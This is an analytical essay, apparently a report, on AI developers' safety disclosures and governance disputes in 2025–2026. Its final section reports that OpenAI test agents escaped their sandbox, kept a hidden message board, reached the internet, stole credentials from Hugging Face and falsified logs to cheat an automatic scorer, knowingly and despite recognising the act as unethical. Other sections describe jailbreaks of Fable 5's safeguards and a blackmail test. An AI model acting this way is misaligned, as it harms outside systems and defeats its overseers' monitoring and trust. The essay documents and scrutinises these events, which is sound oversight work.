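GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous on accuracy alone, while o1 looks as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro on compliance alone, although a thief would gain much more by stealing o1. If 60% accuracy is too dangerous, OpenAI could offer o1 through its own servers while guarding the model against theft, but it should have strengthened GPT-4o's safeguards before any release. If accuracy up to 80% is acceptable, all four models might be fit for use. Bowen and colleagues give these numbers only as an illustration, and a rate of 10–15% on 39 requests is four to six answers.

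In March 2025, few companies reported both kinds of result. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had done so for o1. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards, and Anthropic had used a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often it refused. Meta addressed weapons risks from Llama 3.1 in one sentence that did not say which version it had tested. Chinese developers reported even less.

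Bowen and colleagues want a model's safeguards tested even if the model can't help anyone make a weapon. They accept the objection that this inability alone may justify one release, but the next model may be more capable and will probably rely on the same safeguard methods. Their proposal concerns misuse by people, so it would not have improved the report of the blackmail test.

On misuse, the Opus 4 card partly provided what they asked for. Anthropic tested copies of the model with safeguards and harmlessness training removed. It also reported how often the released model gave harmless answers to clearly harmful requests, which was 98.43% without the new Level 3 safeguards and 98.76% with them. That difference is small, but the safeguards blocked every harmful answer to the biology questions, which is more important. To choose the safety level, Anthropic compiled the scores of every version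 of the model and sent them to its chief executive and board. But the public card gave results for the final model unless it specified otherwise, so readers did not get the full evidence behind the decision.

### Scores without an argument

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) complains that companies publish test scores and declare the model safe without explaining how the scores support that conclusion. Publishing more scores would not resolve this complaint. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI still concluded that its models were just short of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but did not say what score would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison.

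Anthropic's card had the same weakness. For one set of hacking tests, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had generally done better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, yet Anthropic ruled out dangerous hacking ability in Opus 4.

Stein-Perlman also doubted the scores, because outsiders seldom learn how hard a company tried to bring out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, but the score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow the model several attempts.

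A reader of his post replied that high thresholds may be sensible, because existing tests require little long-term memory or learning on the job. A model can therefore match experts on them and still be of limited use to a real attacker. That may well be right, but a regulator can assess the argument only if the company makes it in its report, with some evidence. Otherwise, the regulator can't tell whether the company chose its threshold carefully or looked at the score first and then decided it was acceptable.

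Stein-Perlman wrote in the comments on his post that Anthropic did not rest its safety case on tests like the blackmail test. The public argued about a scenario that played little part in the release decision, and Anthropic gave little explanation of the weapons and hacking results that did matter.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex card, from February 2026, is better on both counts. It defines a "High" level of hacking ability, names three skills that past severe attacks required, assigns a test to each, and describes what each test misses. The model passed 80% of scenarios on simulated networks, up from 53% for its predecessor. The card reports separately on the safeguards, including the jailbreaks. The UK's AISI built a universal jailbreak in only about ten hours. OpenAI said it treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

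The card still leaves gaps. It links one of the three tests to consistency, where it says the predecessor fell short. On that test, the new model scored 90% and the predecessor 87%. The card does not explain why the threshold would lie between those scores. It also concedes that OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and had relied on substitutes. Within days, that admission was central to a legal accusation.

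### A system card as evidence against its publisher

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards on models with High hacking ability, in case they deceived their developers or sabotaged their work. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

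OpenAI defended itself in a note in the card, writing that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High hacking ability occurred together with long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous enough to qualify. A spokesperson told Nolan that substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts supported this, and that the company was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

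Other parts of the card weaken the defence but don't refute it. The section on hacking tests reports signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's testers at CAISI saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI could answer that this autonomy may still fall short of what sabotage would require, but without a robust test neither side could show whether it did.

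The timing invites suspicion because OpenAI announced its narrower reading in the report on the first model to which the broader one would have applied. An honest company might well discover an ambiguity only when it first has to use a rule, but the same ambiguity would be convenient for a company that had missed its own deadline. Publishing a clarification before the release would have been much better evidence of good faith.

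California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the official view is unknown. OpenAI kept publishing after the accusation, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), released on 5 March, again treated a model as High in hacking ability. But other companies' lawyers may have noticed that a candid note in a voluntary document could support a claim for millions of dollars in fines, and that a vaguer framework would have been harder to violate.

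The Midas Project raised the argument again in July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, as saying that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asking where the safeguards were now. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so it doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. But it did invalidate OpenAI's earlier reason for saying that the safeguards were not yet required.

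## The US government's order against Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it had decided not to sell to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and one in the OpenBSD operating system had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In June the company released a related model, Fable 5, with safeguards that it considered strong enough for general use. Three days later the US government restricted Fable 5 because of a jailbreak that Amazon had reported.

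### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Eleven launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could use it to repair their own systems before attackers obtained a similar model. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic described some flaws that the software's maintainers had already repaired. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document about the flaw. The hash revealed nothing about the flaw, but anyone could recompute it once Anthropic released the document, and so confirm that the company had the finding in April. Until then, outsiders had to trust Anthropic's word for most of the flaws it counted.

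The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a different part of the claim, the model's skill at carrying out attacks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

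Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) carried an editorial in which Bloomberg's editorial board praised Anthropic's "public-spirited process" of withholding the model, briefing the government and helping companies to patch their software. Sceptics thought that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence, reported one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and its launch had caused no catastrophe. A few weeks without a catastrophe prove little, but the similar scores are harder to dismiss. If a model on general sale could do much the same, either Anthropic had overstated the danger or OpenAI had understated it.

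The White House appeared to believe the warning. It wanted the government to have wider access to the model, and it called a 17 April meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). But it opposed a plan to give the model to about 70 more companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, as The Next Web reported. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, which set up a voluntary framework, according to DW. Anthropic had worked with several federal agencies while they developed it.

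On the same day, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 new organisations after "close collaboration" with the US government and others. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) summarises a less favourable account that officials gave the Washington Post. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told it of about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the longer list damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Post's sources were anonymous, and Gizmodo pointed out that the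 Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman. This is a reason for caution, because the story shifts attention away from Amazon's part in the affair.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released with fewer safeguards and only to trusted Glasswing partners. In Fable 5, classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

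Anthropic's staff, US government testers, AISI and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards. Anthropic reported in its launch post that none had found a universal jailbreak, but that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. It also said that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

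On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about another matter. Herrera and Nolan report that he mentioned his researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

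At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this was an "is-informed letter", a way of imposing export controls on one named company. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Lawyers writing for Mondaq called this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

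Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It removed all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

### What each side said about the order

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about both the danger and what happened on the Friday. The officials' account comes mostly from anonymous remarks to Axios and from the letter. Anthropic's comes from two public posts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and from sources close to the company.

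| Point in dispute | Officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the order | They spent hours early on Friday asking the company to withdraw Fable 5, without success | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes to remove both models and no details of the threat |
| Seriousness of the jailbreak | It opened up parts of a model whose hacking ability exceeded that of all others | It was narrow, and other public models could do the same things |
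| Grounds for the order | Military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models | The government had supplied only verbal evidence and no specifics in writing |
| What should have happened | Anthropic should have fixed the fault or paused access | The government should have followed a fair and open process set out in law |

Both versions of Friday could be partly true, if the early calls concerned the jailbreak and nobody mentioned national security until the afternoon. The two press accounts of Lutnick's letter can also be reconciled. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), drawing on a copy seen by Bloomberg, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*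 that he cited the fear of foreign military use. Both accounts can be accurate because Lutnick could name the harm he feared without explaining why Fable 5 made it likely.

### How good the evidence was

Anthropic confirms that Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, and several news organisations report that Jassy raised it with the administration. It is less clear why Amazon ran the test. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Fortune (2026) could not confirm this. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. It is not known what the other companies told officials.

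Amazon had reason to keep quiet because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. The order threatened that investment, so Amazon probably did not invent or exaggerate the finding for gain, although Jassy may not have expected such a drastic response. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking ability of every company's frontier models, but the order applied only to Anthropic's.

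Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, an outside expert, read Amazon's report and thought the government had badly overreacted. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that she believed the researchers had obtained help that defenders of computer systems need every day, and that trying to block it would make the model worse for defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls. They argued that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could find flaws in a similar way. Moussouris's review was not fully independent, because Anthropic had requested it and she signed the letter, but she and the other signatories made technical claims that rivals or officials could check.

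Amazon reported that Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. In its first statement, on 12 June, the company had mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and not the exploit code. It had also repeated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but not that AISI had made progress towards one. Neither omission undermines Anthropic's main argument, but a suspicious official would have noticed both.

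These comparisons suggest that the jailbreak added very little to an attacker's abilities. Officials may have been worried instead that safeguards that fail on an easy request might also fail on a dangerous one. That risk matters more for Fable 5 than for a weaker model, because only the safeguards prevent ordinary customers from using the abilities of Mythos 5. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

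Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. It says Amazon's technique got into this margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities behind it. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has reported CAISI's opinion accurately, that opinion is the best evidence that the order was disproportionate, since it comes from inside the department that issued the order.

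The officials' complaint that Anthropic was too dismissive also has some support. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the fault or pause access. Within 18 days of the order, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless programming requests, much as Moussouris had predicted. Whether the fix was worth those false alarms depends on how serious the jailbreak was, and the two sides had no agreed way to judge that.

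### Testing without a rule for acting on the results

Before the release, testers from both governments had studied the safeguards, and Anthropic had written that some jailbreaks would get through. But no one had decided how serious a jailbreak would have to be for the company to withdraw the model. When Amazon found a narrow jailbreak, Anthropic saw it as the kind of minor failure it had predicted, while officials saw it as proof that the release had been careless.

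According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted during the talks on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many experts say no company knows how to build these. A government might reasonably keep such models off the market for that reason, but then it should have objected before 9 June, when it had the same information. Anthropic warned that applying the Fable 5 standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases.

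Anthropic acknowledged afterwards that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools offer
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
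- how easily someone can find out about the technique

Amazon's finding would be a difficult first case for this scale. Based on Anthropic's evidence, it would score low on the first criterion and probably the second. But the technique was simple and the press published it within days, so it would score high on the last criterion and perhaps the third. The proposal, as outlined, does not say how to combine the scores. An official who gave most weight to the last two criteria could still call for a shutdown, and Anthropic could still call that absurd, but they could at least use the scale to see where they disagreed.

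Both sides would also need to trust whoever applied it. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw Moussouris, the reviewer Anthropic chose, as a "radical Democrat", and that choosing her might have worsened the dispute and even led to the controls. The source added that it did not help that Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity chief whom Trump had fired, vouched for her analysis. Her supposed politics have no bearing on whether other models can find the same flaws. But officials who distrusted Anthropic discounted her for these reasons and also because the company had picked her alone, which was a fairer objection.

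### A government that kept its evidence to itself

The government withheld its reasons for the order from Anthropic, whereas arguments about disclosure usually concern what developers withhold. It also did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, so lawyers at first had to rely on Anthropic's description of it.

The economists' reasoning about silence also applies to governments, so an observer may suspect that officials who show no evidence have none. This inference is weaker in national security cases, because officials may hold intelligence that they cannot reveal without exposing its source. For example, they might have known that a foreign intelligence service was trying to use Fable 5, which could justify keeping the evidence from the public. But it is a poorer reason for telling Anthropic almost nothing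 about a jailbreak, because the company already had what it believed was the underlying report and only it could fix the flaw.

Because of the secrecy, Anthropic also could not answer fully. The company could show that the Amazon finding was minor, but not that the government had relied on nothing else. Without a full explanation, other people guessed at motives. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not dare to defy the White House. An administration official seemed to confirm the licensing claim by saying that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary framework.

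Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The laws behind it were not written for publicly available AI systems that customers use online without receiving a copy, and courts have sometimes treated published computer code as protected speech. No court ruled on whether the order was legal before the government withdrew it, so developers could not tell from this case what the law allowed officials to do with a damaging test result.

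That uncertainty gives developers a reason to disclose less. Officials singled out Anthropic's models because of their exceptional hacking ability, which Anthropic had heavily publicised in April. A rival with a similar model could conclude that it would be safer to play down its results. Researchers who find jailbreaks might also hesitate if reporting them to the government can shut down a product that they or their employer depend on. One Amazon engineer said colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched". These effects are plausible, but nobody has shown that any company withheld a finding because of the order. Anthropic responded by inviting more reports through a new programme for outside researchers who find jailbreaks in Fable 5.

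### What Anthropic promised

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic offered the government closer access and listed four commitments in its post of 30 June. It would give chosen government bodies early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, and its staff would help test both. It would promptly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. It would provide staff and computing power for joint research. And it would work towards a voluntary standard for all frontier developers, which it hoped would become binding regulation. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation on testing.

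Lutnick's version was shorter and left him more power. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW summarised, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

Judged by conduct, these terms are mixed evidence of trust. Anthropic would now give officials more damaging information than before, but it made the offer while its best models were off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Officials accepted promises in place of a licence requirement, which suggests some confidence, but they kept the requirement as a threat. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

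### The quarrel with the Pentagon as a rival explanation

The administration had disliked Anthropic long before Amazon tested Fable 5. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Pentagon's supply-chain designation followed in February 2026, the first ever given to a US business. It barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models and defence contractors from using them on Pentagon work. On this view, officials who already considered Anthropic hostile and thought it exaggerated the dangers of its technology seized on the first jailbreak to punish it.

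Some of the evidence fits. The Decoder reported that a source told Axios the escalation may have had less to do with the security risk than with the wider relationship with Anthropic. The officials' contempt for Moussouris also fits, and so does the order's narrow target, since Jassy had warned about all the leading companies.

But the quarrel does not easily explain what happened between its start and the order. In those months the White House held friendly talks with Amodei, approved 111 more organisations for Mythos Preview and, according to the source close to Anthropic, let Fable 5 go on sale without objecting. An administration looking for an excuse could have acted sooner. If the Post's account is right, the security agencies turned against Anthropic because the list of organisations with access to Mythos was growing, and the dispute was about control of a dangerous model and how promptly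 the company had told officials who was using it.

How the order ended is also evidence against the Pentagon dispute as its main cause. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic changed a classifier and promised more testing and reporting. None of the published commitments concerned autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the issues on which the company had refused the Pentagon, and the supply-chain designation stayed in place. The dispute more probably affected how officials interpreted the jailbreak and made them less patient with a company that called it minor.

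## An account that grew with each report: OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of two of its models with some of their safeguards switched off. AI agents running on the models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to cheat on the test.

Over the next six weeks, the two companies and a team of outside reviewers published several accounts, most of which made the incident look larger, longer or easier to prevent. Members of Congress responded with more questions. Any company that loses control of its agents can expect officials to doubt its competence, but by September two lawmakers were also complaining about OpenAI's honesty, saying it had held back information.

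### From an unknown intruder to OpenAI

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it earlier that week. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agent it was. OpenAI wrote in its later technical report that it had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an alarm led OpenAI's staff to agents breaking into the company's own research systems. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, which Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picked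 out as his favourite detail.

OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) identified GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed "pre-release model", said both had run with reduced safeguards, and called its findings preliminary. It did not say when the break-in happened or how many agents were involved. It also said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity that set off the alarm on 19 July, but readers could easily have thought OpenAI had noticed the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Reuters soon reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week.

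Researchers and executives wanted OpenAI to explain more. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who said the company should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at a rival company, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know how the agent had justified its behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, posted 13 points to investigate, including whether the two models had colluded. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. At this stage, critics were complaining that OpenAI had explained too little and were not accusing it of misleading anyone.

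OpenAI updated its announcement on 28 July to report that agents had used other people's accounts on four outside services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It also said that the "pre-release" model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had helped exploit Hugging Face.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such changes do not mean public reporting has failed, because a dated correction preserves what a company knew and when, whereas changing the text silently would have been a failure. This is a sensible rule, but a company can follow it and still leave out something readers would want to know. In August OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had taken part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. That model belonged to the same family as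 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. The assurance of 28 July remained true, because it concerned only the attack on Hugging Face, but it was less reassuring than it had sounded.

### What the August accounts added

OpenAI gave its next account on 5 August in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. It revealed that agents meant to work in isolation had communicated through an improvised message board. Agents had used such boards during training since May, and they had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Before the talk, the public knew of an attack lasting a few days, but not that related behaviour went back at least two months.

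Two reports followed on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the outside review, by METR and Redwood Research, was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In its report, OpenAI traced the first sign of the behaviour to 20 April, when an agent wrote an arbitrary file to an internal software service that agents later used as their message board. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet.

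The report also described three occasions before the break-in when OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
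- On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had crashed the service, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios put these missed warnings in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, OpenAI explained that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident had not known of the message board or understood its significance. That is believable in a large company, but staff investigating on 27 June had identified the board only eight days before the incident, so the failure was in passing the information on. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

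The number of agents came from the outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI had said in July that its models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly looking for clues about the automatic scorer. The agents had already worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way, so they were looking for a way to make a false solution pass.

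In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested, based on Hugging Face's technical account, that the models might not have considered their work cheating. Wijk and colleagues later reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but had joined it anyway.

The two August reports seem to conflict on whether the agents succeeded in tampering with records of their actions. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had seen had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI had given them, about 7% of the total, all of them small and obvious tests of the technique. The reports may refer to different logs or different runs. But the reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims, so nobody resolved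 the difference for readers.

### The terms of the outside review

Two of the three reviewers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work at METR. OpenAI also admitted Greenblatt, one of the people publicly pressing it for answers, who had posted his list of questions only days before the review began. METR took no payment for the review but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at about $400,000.

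The reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the review, about which models were involved and the models' instructions, actions, reasoning and cooperation. OpenAI had asked for one of the questions, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

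These limits excluded much of what an official would want to know. The reviewers could not investigate the May message boards or the compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs, and they did not study how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a fuller inquiry that METR had proposed. That inquiry would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, and it could take weeks or months. OpenAI's own report discussed both the role of training and the company's remedies, but no outsider checked its account of them.

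OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the review, except a general description of the review's scope and terms. It limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the reviewers' private report contained more than 100. It also cut some details of the main model's training and use. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

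They were unusually frank about the pressure of depending on developers for access. They knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident, and they wrote that this had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

OpenAI gave the reviewers more transcripts as the work went on. They began with about 80 agent transcripts and had about 285 after their second visit. In their draft of 7 August, they warned that these covered only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI repeated the reviewers' calculation, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited them back to study a much larger set. They ended with about 1,300 transcripts, covering just over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

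### What the reviewers could not establish

Most of the 1,300 transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on this model. The reviewers found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had misled them.

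The reviewers also could not be certain that the evidence was intact. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of the surrounding systems that they could feasibly have altered or deleted messages. The reviewers thought such tampering unlikely but could not rule it out. They also could not rule out that transcripts had been falsified more skilfully than in the tests they had found. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

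A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong directed all his criticism at OpenAI. He objected that it had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. He wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access given to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes. The comparison is useful because an airline does not decide which days a crash investigator may examine. But the NTSB has legal powers, and without the restrictions there could well have been no review in this case.

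### Questions from Congress

On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee sent OpenAI the first letter from Congress about the breach, asking for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Citing OpenAI's statements of 21 and 28 July and press reports, they expressed concern that OpenAI's controls had failed and that the company had apparently not detected the attack while it was happening.

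Rep. Casar's office (2026) published a much longer letter on 10 August. Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, and 28 other House members asked OpenAI 23 questions and told it to release its logs of the incident by 24 August. They wanted a timeline, the models' instructions and a count of similar escapes over the past year. OpenAI had already answered at least one of the questions five days earlier, when it explained at Black Hat how it learned of its role.

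Much of this letter, and of the demands that came after it, drew on information that OpenAI or its reviewers had volunteered.

| Published information | How lawmakers used it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy (system card, February) | Casar asked how OpenAI would comply with its own safety framework now that its models clearly had such autonomy |
| Agents had used "a few accounts" during other tests (update, 28 July) | Casar asked which tests and services these were, and whether OpenAI would publish the details |
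| The prototype was never meant for release (update, 28 July) | Casar asked whether OpenAI's next model came from the same family |
| Staff had investigated alerts on 27 June and 5 July (report, 26 August) | Casar complained that OpenAI had let its tests continue |
| The outside review covered only 26 June to 13 July (review, 26 August) | Casar and Senator Josh Hawley objected that the reviewers had seen too little |

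OpenAI replied to Casar on 31 August, a week after his deadline. Casar (2026) answered on 2 September that the reply was insufficient. By his account, OpenAI had not released the logs and had referred him to the Black Hat talk, the reports of 26 August, and technical reports by Hugging Face and by the maker of the software the agents had exploited. The questions he listed as still open included how OpenAI had classified the models under its safety framework, how many times models had reached the internet without permission, and whether monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, as Reuters had reported. He also wrote that the reply named no government agency that OpenAI had told about the incident, which is a separate matter from whether state law required it to tell one. He asked for full answers by 15 September.

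Casar was right that the incident was far larger than OpenAI's first statement suggested, but some of his other charges went further than the reports. He wrote that OpenAI let its tests continue after both the June and the July alerts. That was true in June, but in July OpenAI paused some tests while it made repairs. He also wrote that agents had falsified records "to avoid detection". The reviewers found that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and found only weak signs of attempts to deceive people. "Supervised" was Casar's own word for the reviewers' access, though they did work on OpenAI's premises with data the company had selected or collected for them.

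Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an inquiry on 8 September. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reports that he called the company's decisions before the breach "reckless" and accused it of withholding important details from its technical report. He also faulted it for not giving the outside reviewers more information and resources. He demanded internal communications, extensive technical information and the reasons for OpenAI's leaders' decisions by 1 October. The demand is a sign of distrust, whatever the company sent in response.

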